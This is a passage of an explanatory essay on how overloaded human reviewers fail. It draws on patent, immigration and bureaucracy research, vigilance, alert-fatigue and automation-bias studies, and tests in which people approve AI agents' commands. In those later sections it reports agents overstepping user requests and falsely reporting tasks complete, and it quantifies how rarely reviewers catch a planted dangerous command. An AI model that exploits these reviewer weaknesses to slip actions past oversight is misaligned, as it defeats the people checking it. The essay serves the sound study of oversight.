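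The Board's backlog fell from 56,000 cases in August 2002 to about 28,000 in January 2006, according to a later Department of Justice fact sheet, while more than 40,000 new cases arrived each year. But many more people then challenged the Board's decisions in the federal courts of appeals, so much of the work moved to judges with crowded dockets of their own. The Washington Times (2008) quotes one of them, Robert Katzmann, who said the caseload had "increased dramatically" because of decisions by the executive branch. Caseloads also grew below the Board, where immigration judges handled about 1,500 cases each in the latest year the newspaper reports, up from about 1,240 in 2000.

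The department answered its critics that the courts still upheld more than 90% of the Board's decisions and that this rate had not changed significantly. This is reasonable evidence that quality did not collapse, but the number of mistakes could still have risen. In a hypothetical example, if the courts overturn 10% of 1,000 cases one year and 10% of 5,000 a few years later, the wrong decisions they find rise from 100 to 500. Some wrong decisions may also never reach the courts. AILA points out that some people do not know how to appeal, cannot afford to or face language barriers, and that the law bars the courts from reviewing many types of immigration decision.

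This is the weakest study design so far because it compares one tribunal before and after a reform that changed several things at once. Any reform that cleared the backlog would have caused part of the surge in court appeals, since more people would have had decisions to appeal.

### Too many duties for the staff

Patent examiners and Board members do one kind of work, but many public officials have to carry out dozens of programmes. Their overload comes from more duties as well as more cases.

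*The Political Economy of Bureaucratic Overload* (Dasgupta and Kapur, 2020) draws on a nationwide survey of rural development officials in India, including diaries of how they spent their time. The officials had far too few resources for their responsibilities, a more mundane problem than the corruption or capture that researchers often blame for failing programmes. Offices with fewer resources carried out programmes less well, plausibly because officials could not give enough time to management. However, resources were not assigned to offices at random, so bad local governance, for example, might explain both the thin staffing and the poor programmes.

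Research on late wage payments in India gives the overload explanation some support. VoxDev, a website on development economics, describes two usual explanations for the delays. One is that officials know where payments are stuck and leave them there because delay brings them income. The other is that officials mean well but are too overwhelmed to use the data they have. *Rethinking bureaucracy*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, describes a test of an app called PayDash, which rearranged existing government data so that officials could easily see which payments needed action. Officials who used it processed payments faster, although the test added no staff, money or incentives. This result fits overload better, because officials who were deliberately holding up payments would have had little use for a clearer list.

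Politicians often have little incentive to fix overload. Dasgupta and Kapur found that offices got fewer resources where responsibility for results was less clear. When responsibility is unclear, it is hard for voters to reward a politician for staffing an office properly.

Christoph Knill, Yves Steinebach and their co-authors study a similar mismatch in richer countries. They trace it to *policy accumulation*, in which governments keep adding policies without a matching increase in the staff who must carry them out. *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* (Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues, 2024) examines the resulting gap between what agencies must do and what they can do. *Bureaucratic Overburdening in Advanced Democracies* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hinterleitner and colleagues) finds that overburdening is a general trend, though its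 extent depends on a country's institutions.

The gap between an agency's duties and its staff can widen without anyone deciding that it should, even if the agency hires people every year. If duties grow by 3% a year and staff by 1%, each official will have about 22% more to do after 10 years and about 48% more after 20.

Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage*, call the usual response *policy triage*, in which an agency chooses which tasks to put first and which to neglect. A reviewer with a long queue makes a similar choice, but between cases rather than duties. Zink, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage*, compare agencies in five European countries and find that the amount of triage differs a good deal even within one country. Knill and colleagues give England's Environment Agency,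 originally planned as an integrated "one-stop shop", as an example of frequent and severe triage.

Knill and colleagues attribute the differences to three factors:

- **Blame.** Politicians who can blame the agency for failures can give it new duties without paying for them.
- **Lobbying power.** Some agencies are better placed than others to win more money and staff.
- **Internal effort.** Committed staff can absorb part of the load by reorganising their work and repairing badly designed policies.

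The blame factor applies readily to a company that sets output targets for AI-assisted work. If managers take credit for the output and reviewers are blamed for missed faults, managers have little reason to account for review hours when they set the targets.

Much of this evidence comes from comparing agencies that differ in many ways, which makes it hard to separate overload from other causes of poor performance. In *Administrative overload and policy triage*, Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2025) look for causal evidence by studying the introduction of the Acid Rain Program, a US scheme to cut power-station emissions. They argue that adding a policy without adding staff can make the whole set of policies less effective, because officials take time from existing work to carry it out.

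### Which way the errors lean

The agencies' experience suggests that when reviewers are short of time, their decisions shift predictably towards whichever outcome takes the least work, rather than just including more mistakes of every kind. The agency's procedures determine which outcome takes the least work.

| Agency | Easiest course under pressure | Work that shrinks | Where the cost may reappear |
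|---|---|---|---|
| US Patent Office | Grant the patent | Searches and arguments about obviousness | Competitors and courts |
| FDA | Decide before the deadline | Final deliberation, labelling | Patients |
| Board of Immigration Appeals | Affirm the judge's decision | Written reasons and extra readers | Federal courts, and people who cannot appeal |
| Rural offices in India | Leave the matter waiting | Management | Residents who depend on the programmes |

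The patent case is the clearest example. Examiners have to give reasons only when they refuse a patent, so they grant more when they have less time. Similarly, Board members could use the short form of decision only to affirm a judge's decision, not to overturn one. At Cigna, refusal was the easy outcome because the software had already selected the claims to reject and a doctor only had to sign.

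The FDA is a less clear example. It can meet a deadline by refusing a drug as well as by approving it, and a refusal sends the work back to the company. Carpenter and colleagues left refused drugs out of their analysis, partly because the FDA does not consistently release data on them, so their results cannot show whether deadlines also lead the agency to refuse good drugs.

Approving an AI agent's action usually takes one click. A reviewer who refuses may have to explain why, find another way to do the task, and deal with a colleague who is waiting for it. If the pattern from the agencies holds, overloaded reviewers of AI will err mostly by approving actions they should have refused.

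In agencies, as in software teams, delay is easier to see than careless checking. Carpenter and colleagues point out that anyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and the penalty is quick and certain, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to emerge. Frakes and Wasserman describe the same imbalance at the Patent Office, which called waiting times its "biggest challenge" in its 2008 annual report. Seven years later, government inspectors concluded that the Office's procedures for checking the quality of examiners' decisions were largely ineffective.

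Light review can still be sensible if someone else catches the important mistakes later. The law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that longer patent examinations might not be worth their cost, since only a small fraction of applications ever lead to a lawsuit. Frakes and Wasserman reach the opposite conclusion with newer estimates. They calculate that giving every examiner as much time as those at grade GS-7 get would save more in litigation costs than it would add to payroll. Both sides assume that a court can cancel a bad patent if a competitor challenges it.

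### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI reviewers often lack that backstop. An inventor who receives a refusal can appeal or file again, and a person facing deportation can at least try the federal courts. Both know that a decision was made and have a strong reason to contest it. When a reviewer wrongly approves an AI agent's action, the agent has nothing to appeal, and the user usually wanted the task done. Anyone harmed may never learn that there was an approval. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no part in the decision to send them a false tip, and for two months nobody told them where it had come from.

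The prospect of an appeal can make reviewers less cautious. Patent applicants contest refusals but never grants, so a tired examiner has one more reason to approve an application. But agencies can also learn from appeals that something is going wrong. The surge of immigration cases in the federal courts was public and easy to count, and it led judges and lawyers to criticise the Board openly. A company whose reviewers approve too much may get no comparable warning until an accident happens.

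The work to be reviewed can also grow much faster with AI. The Board's caseload took four years to double, and the department did not finish changing its procedures until 2002. The Patent Office left its time allowances largely unchanged from 1976 until 2010, when it added two hours per application. At the software company that set out to double its output, the number of pull requests tripled in little more than a year. Hiring and training reviewers takes time, so an organisation whose workload grows that fast will probably have to choose between delay and lighter review before new staff can help. The agencies' history may therefore understate the problem for AI oversight.

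AI oversight is easier in other respects. A company can slow or stop its agents whenever it likes, whereas the Patent Office and the Board cannot turn cases away. The company can also reverse many software changes within minutes, which nobody can do with a deportation or the harm from a drug. These advantages help only if managers are willing to give up some output, a decision politicians avoided when they added duties without adding staff.

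The time available for each decision also differs. Even the busiest patent examiners had about ten hours for a simple invention, and they worked on a limited number of applications in a field they knew. A person who approves an agent's commands may have a few seconds for each and see hundreds in a day. The agency studies measure the effect of giving trained people fewer hours to investigate, so they are much less informative about a reviewer who has enough time to read each request but stops reading them after the first hundred.

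## Why does a reviewer's attention fail?

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve something dangerous. People usually blame fatigue, a word that covers several problems with different causes. Attention can lapse during a long watch. People also miss things they rarely encounter, even when fresh, and they stop responding to warnings that are usually wrong. A long run of decisions may also wear down judgment, although that claim is now in serious doubt. Automation bias is a separate problem.

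Advice on reviewing AI output often lumps together different reasons a reviewer's attention fails. For example, *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, from the newsletter behavioralengineer, recommends breaks and short review blocks for both lapsing attention and worn-out judgment. But breaks can't help with a warning that is wrong 98% of the time.

### Watching for a rare signal

During the Second World War the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators became less accurate the longer they watched their screens, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. He then reproduced the problem in the laboratory. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and participants had to report its occasional double steps.

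In Mackworth's experiments, people watching a pointer for occasional double steps missed more of them after the first half hour, a decline now known as the *vigilance decrement*. A half-hour break, a telephone call during the session or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so reminding reviewers to stay alert will probably do little. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's work.

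Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still disagree about its cause. Much of the argument uses signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a target. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The *criterion* is how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. Sensitivity has a simple formula:

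**sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.9. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag anything, those figures might fall to 70% and 0.8%. The d′ is still about 2.9, so the reviewer can tell dangerous actions from safe ones as well as before, but now misses three times as many dangerous ones.

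Early studies mostly attributed the vigilance decrement to a stricter criterion, meaning that people became more cautious about reporting a signal. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions and concluded that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, often falls too. Critics replied that this could be an artefact. Most people in these experiments raise almost no false alarms, so when they become more cautious their hit rate drops but their false-alarm rate can barely fall, and the formula shows a loss of sensitivity that never happened. A reanalysis of one large study found that lapses, periods in which people failed to respond, explained the data better than lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity, and they expect several causes to operate at once.

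One of those causes is a change in expectations, which has little to do with tiredness. People often start a session expecting more targets than there are, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this account.

These findings apply to only some kinds of reviewing, because the signal in the experiments usually vanishes within moments. By 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded from the research that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. Someone watching a live feed of an AI agent's actions is in much the same position as a radar operator, but a proposed software change stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it.

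### Missing what is rarely there

Rare targets are easy to miss even when they stay in view. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this *prevalence effect* with letters, driving hazards, luggage scans and medical images.

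Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this rarity makes radiologists miss more cancers in real screening. Over nine months they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work than in that session, where half the cases had cancer. They may have read more carefully in the session because it was plainly a test, so rarity might not account for the whole difference.

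Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professional radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices.

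The average shift is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified. But the direction of the shift is consistent enough that they expect almost any future study to find the same direction.

A leading explanation is that people searching for something use one threshold for how much evidence they need before calling an item a target and another for how long they search before giving up. The rarity of targets seems to affect both. When targets are rare, people searching X-rays of luggage answer "nothing there" sooner and look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

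Feedback after every decision makes the problem worse. When targets are rare, nearly all of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens people's expectation of finding nothing. When people sort items into categories without feedback, they can instead stretch a category to include milder cases as real ones become rarer. In searches, withholding feedback usually weakens the prevalence effect without reversing it. Reviewers of AI actions seldom learn whether an approval was right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how many rare dangers these reviewers would miss.

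The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was placing short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among longer stretches without feedback. Participants found more rare targets afterwards but also raised more false alarms. Planting test items among real cases relies on a similar idea.

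### Alarms that are usually wrong

Hospital prescribing software alerts doctors when two drugs may interact badly, and doctors override most of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), reported an average of 90%, and the rate stayed high even where hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts.

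These figures sound alarming, but dismissing most warnings can be correct. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 actions by an AI system is dangerous. The reviewer from the earlier example catches 90% of the dangerous actions, wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, and passes everything flagged to a senior colleague. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Actions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 90 |
| Safe | 99,900 | 4,995 |
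| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags are real, or 1.8%. The general formula is:

**share of flags that are real = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)**

where b is the share of actions that are dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the share of safe actions wrongly flagged. Most flags are false because there are 999 safe actions for every dangerous one, so even a small error rate on the safe ones swamps the real finds. Catching every dangerous action would raise the share of real flags only to 2.0%. Cutting the wrong flags from 5% of safe actions to 0.5% would raise it to about 15%.

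The senior colleague has to open between 56 and 57 flags, on average, to find one dangerous action, which takes nearly five hours at five minutes per flag. Ignoring the flags is a sensible use of time if the typical dangerous action is a rude email that takes ten minutes to put right, but five hours is worth spending to prevent the deletion of a customer database. However, the person who saves time by ignoring the flags is often not the person who loses the data.

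Reviewers may skip flags because they don't find them reliable, much as people ignore car alarms in the street. This is different from tiredness, since a well-rested colleague would have the same reason to skip them. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quotes a clinician whose hospital lacked effective alerts: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there."

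So the override rate alone can't show whether doctors have stopped paying attention. In the example, someone who examined every flag perfectly would still dismiss 98% of them. The share of overrides that were mistakes is a better measure, but it ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed. They also found no consistent way of measuring alert fatigue.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One is overload, in which clinicians get so many alerts, many of them uninformative, that they can't pick out the ones that matter. The other is *habituation*, in which people respond less to an alert simply because they have seen it many times. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who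 received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and 2013.

Each additional reminder clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting any given one. A rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop. But clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload on its own did not seem to matter.

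If extra reminders really cause the 30% drop, adding more can soon reduce the total number a clinician acts on. For example, a clinician with a 40% chance of acting on a lone reminder would have about a 20% chance of acting on each of three, and would act on 0.59 per visit on average. With five reminders, the chance for each would fall below 10% and the average to 0.48. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit. However, Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who got more reminders may also have had patients with more complicated needs.

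They found little sign of habituation. Clinicians did not respond less over time to six newly introduced reminders, though only 46 clinicians provided data for this test. A study they cite found the opposite with alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. So there is better evidence that people ignore numerous and repetitive alerts than that exposure alone makes them respond less. The same distinction matters for approval fatigue, the habit of approving that people can develop after many requests from an AI agent.

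### Do people decide worse after many decisions?

*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making decisions uses up mental effort, so people increasingly choose whatever is easiest. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence, from 1,112 Israeli parole board rulings by eight judges over 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with breaks for a morning snack and lunch. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour started at about 65%, fell almost to zero by the end of each session, and returned to about 65% after the break.

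Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on refusal, which leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written reasons were about half as long. The pattern resembles that among patent examiners, who also drift towards the decision that takes less work, but in judges it appears within hours.

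The interpretation assumes that the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order depended on when lawyers arrived, and that judges chose their breaks without knowing which cases came next. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) disputed this in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, after interviewing lawyers, a parole judge and others involved, and examining 227 more decisions. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but did not report whether it was still as large.

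Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed how judges who never tire could produce the same pattern. Suppose a judge avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that would end in a favourable ruling are short enough, compared with 46% of the refusals. Refusals therefore become more common towards the end of a session. In Glöckner's simulation, this made favourable rulings decline about as steeply as they did in the real data. The explanation requires judges to guess roughly how long the next case will take. When Glöckner removed that assumption, the way Danziger and colleagues had trimmed their data still produced a decline, but only of about 15%.

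The original effect is suspiciously large. Glöckner calculates it at 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect, and Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, argues that this is too large to be psychological. There is also reason to doubt the underlying theory, *ego depletion*, which holds that self-control and decision-making draw on a limited mental resource. When 23 laboratories repeated an ego-depletion experiment with 2,142 participants, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero.

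That failure weakens the explanation for the parole pattern but doesn't show that the pattern is false. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) found a similar but weaker decline in newly collected data from the same parole system. The researchers report that neither lawyers nor the planning of session lengths seems to be the main cause. Two of the four also worked on the original study, so an independent test would be more convincing.

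In one analysis of 605,835 forecasts, described in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, financial analysts also became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics and opioids later in the day. The prescribing results are hard to interpret because patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early.

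*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a test designed to avoid this problem. The researchers studied nurses at a Swedish telephone advice service, who rate how urgently each caller needs care, and fixed their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data. The full dataset contained 231,076 calls to 174 nurses, but the main comparison used about 9,600 afternoon calls, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped and callers reached nurses from either shift more or less at random. The morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four.

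The morning nurses were not meaningfully more likely to fall back on their usual rating or to play safe by rating calls as more urgent, the two effects expected from decision fatigue. The result was the same when comparing calls just before and just after breaks. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one.

In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m. Andersson and colleagues think this rise probably reflects changes in who calls and which clinics are open, though it could easily be mistaken for decision fatigue.

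The study covers only one service, whose nurses follow a software guide. It also measures which ratings the nurses chose, not whether the ratings were correct, so it could miss mistakes that cancel out on average. It is still much stronger evidence than a trend over the day, and it makes a large, general effect within an ordinary shift unlikely, though a smaller effect in some kinds of work remains possible. Klein and Feltmate, however, report that losing even part of a night's sleep has moderate to large effects on simple tests of alertness.

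Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects that writers on AI in law cite the "hungry judge" finding to argue for automated decision aids, although the finding is doubtful.

### What breaks, rotation and fewer requests should do

The vigilance decrement, the prevalence effect and the tendency to ignore unreliable or repetitive alarms are all well supported. The evidence for decision fatigue is not strong enough to plan around. The four mechanisms lead to different predictions about how to organise a reviewer's work, but researchers have tested only some of these predictions directly.

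| Mechanism | Breaks | Rotating reviewers | Fewer requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Help | Helps if people swap before their attention drops | Helps mainly by slowing a fast stream |
| Prevalence effect | Little help | Little help, unless the new reviewer has recently seen many real targets | Helps only if the share of dangerous cases rises |
| Ignoring unreliable alarms | Little help | Helps briefly, until the new reviewer learns how often the alarms are wrong | Helps, especially if false and repeated alarms go first |
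| Decision fatigue, if real | Help | Helps | Helps |

Short breaks can help people watching a live feed. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. There is much less reason to expect breaks to help somebody working through a queue of written requests.

Feedback helped Mackworth's participants stay alert, but in searches for rare targets, feedback after every decision makes people more reluctant to report one. A company that tells its reviewers "correct, that was safe" hundreds of times a day could be training them to miss the rare unsafe case.

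Which actions are removed from review matters more than how many. If a reviewer sees a random tenth of the actions, 1 in 1,000 is still dangerous and only 1.8% of the reviewer's flags are still correct. If a filter removes nine in ten of the safe actions and none of the dangerous ones, about 1 in 100 of the remaining actions is dangerous, and about 15% of the same reviewer's flags are correct. Real filters are unlikely to be this accurate, and the reviewer will never see any dangerous action that a filter removes by mistake.

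## How well do people check the work of AI systems?

Most research on attention concerns people who search for something unaided, whereas someone checking an AI system starts with an answer on the screen. Many laws assume that people can judge such answers well. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares the assumptions in 41 policy documents on the subject from around the world with the research.

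The documents take three approaches, and Green sees a problem with each:

- **Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine.** The best-known example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An agency can escape the restriction by having an employee rubber-stamp each result.
- **Fourteen stress that officials can overrule the algorithm.** Officials often do so at the wrong times. US judges, for example, frequently detained defendants whom a risk-scoring tool had recommended for release.
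- **Seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.** None of them defines it precisely, and most judges and officials already have the power to override, which these policies treat as essential.

Green concludes that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. Requiring it anyway gives false reassurance about faulty algorithms and shifts blame for their mistakes onto the employee who signed off. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes a similar result, in which adding a human made people more willing to use automated decisions but made those decisions less accurate.

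Reviewers do sometimes catch errors. In an evaluation Green cites, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare tool. Much of the other evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Reviewers can't look up the right answer when they judge a forecast, so poor results on forecasts don't prove that people would miss a command that deletes a database.

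### When the machine's answer is wrong

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, showed that the effect can be large. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

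| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how often radiologists make mistakes in practice. The AI was simulated, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against generalising directly from the results. Every mammogram also came with an AI suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how well the same radiologists would have done without one.

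*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a real product, an AI system that marks suspicious areas in breast-screening cases. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, interpreted the same cases with the AI system. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with it.

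By contrast, readers did better with the AI's help when it raised false alarms. They correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases it wrongly marked, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms.

Eye-tracking suggests that readers searched the scans with missed cancers slightly less actively when they had the AI. Their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, which seems too small a difference to explain the large drop in detection. The trial was small, and everyone read the cases without the AI first, so the order could have affected the results.

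Less experienced readers of medical scans seem to follow AI's false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a trial in which nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with or without it.

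Experience may therefore protect people better against false alarms than against false reassurance, though these trials are too small to confirm this. False reassurance is probably the more common problem for people overseeing AI agents, because an agent that has made a mistake will often report that the task is complete.

### Why AI can help reviewers and still weaken oversight

Other recent trials found that AI improves radiologists' work. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that AI helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. In that study, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and with AI they were 4% better on a combined measure of how well they separated cancers from healthy cases, although sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ (Hall, 2025). Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology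 residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

These findings are compatible with automation bias, because an AI that is usually right can raise average accuracy while making people worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten, and readers become 32 percentage points less likely to find those cancers, as in the trial by Taib and colleagues. Overall detection then falls by 3.2 points. If the AI also raises detection of the other cancers by 3.6 points, the two effects cancel out, and any larger gain leaves patients better off on average.

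Even if a trial shows that doctors do better with AI than alone, it may not show that they oversee the AI well. To test oversight, researchers need to look separately at the cases the AI gets wrong.

### Do people correct a discriminatory AI?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that they knew might discriminate. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

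The researchers had already asked 528 members of the public to do timed sums and play a game that involved repaying a loan. They used the results to train AI systems to predict who would perform well. A "generic" version, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version left out those two inputs.

Each professional then chose which applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs, and was paid according to how a chosen applicant had performed. One group worked without AI, one had the fair AI and one had the generic AI. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

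The warning made little difference, since participants followed the two systems equally often. Participants working alone slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

However, participants often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, although following its advice would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice *algorithm aversion*. In signal detection terms, participants had a strict criterion for accepting advice but little ability to tell good advice from bad. Making overseers more sceptical will not help much if they come to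 doubt good and bad advice equally.

The payment scheme limits what the experiment can show about fairness. Participants earned more for picking strong performers and nothing extra for avoiding discrimination, so they had little financial reason to correct the generic AI. But real employers may create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

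### One dangerous command among many

An AI agent asks for approval while it works, so the person checking it may face dozens of small decisions in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains the largest test so far of how carefully people make these decisions. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, has a manual mode in which the user approves commands and an auto mode in which a separate AI classifier decides which commands to block.

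Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that it allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

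| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% (937 commands) to 89.6% (943).

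Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked through quickly from the start, or later requests may have differed in other ways.

Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures. If everyone had done as well as the early testers, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. More than four in five early testers approved the dangerous command, perhaps because they did not read it, did not understand it or were already in the habit of approving commands in their own work.

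People may well be more careful in real life, since the testers were not working on their own code and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. But people often take more care than usual when they know that someone is evaluating them.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. It chose the dangerous commands and built the classifier, so the 89% may make its product look better than it is. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and it still recommends that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

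The company's interest gives less reason to doubt how often the testers failed. Even if they had caught three times as many dangerous commands under careful conditions, they would still have approved about three in five.

### A test in which people did better

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually let 40% of these through.

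In the same study, an AI model that reviewed each action blocked about 54%. The difference between the model and the human reviewers is small enough to be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that software always outperforms people at this task.

Several differences between the two studies may explain why the human results are so far apart:

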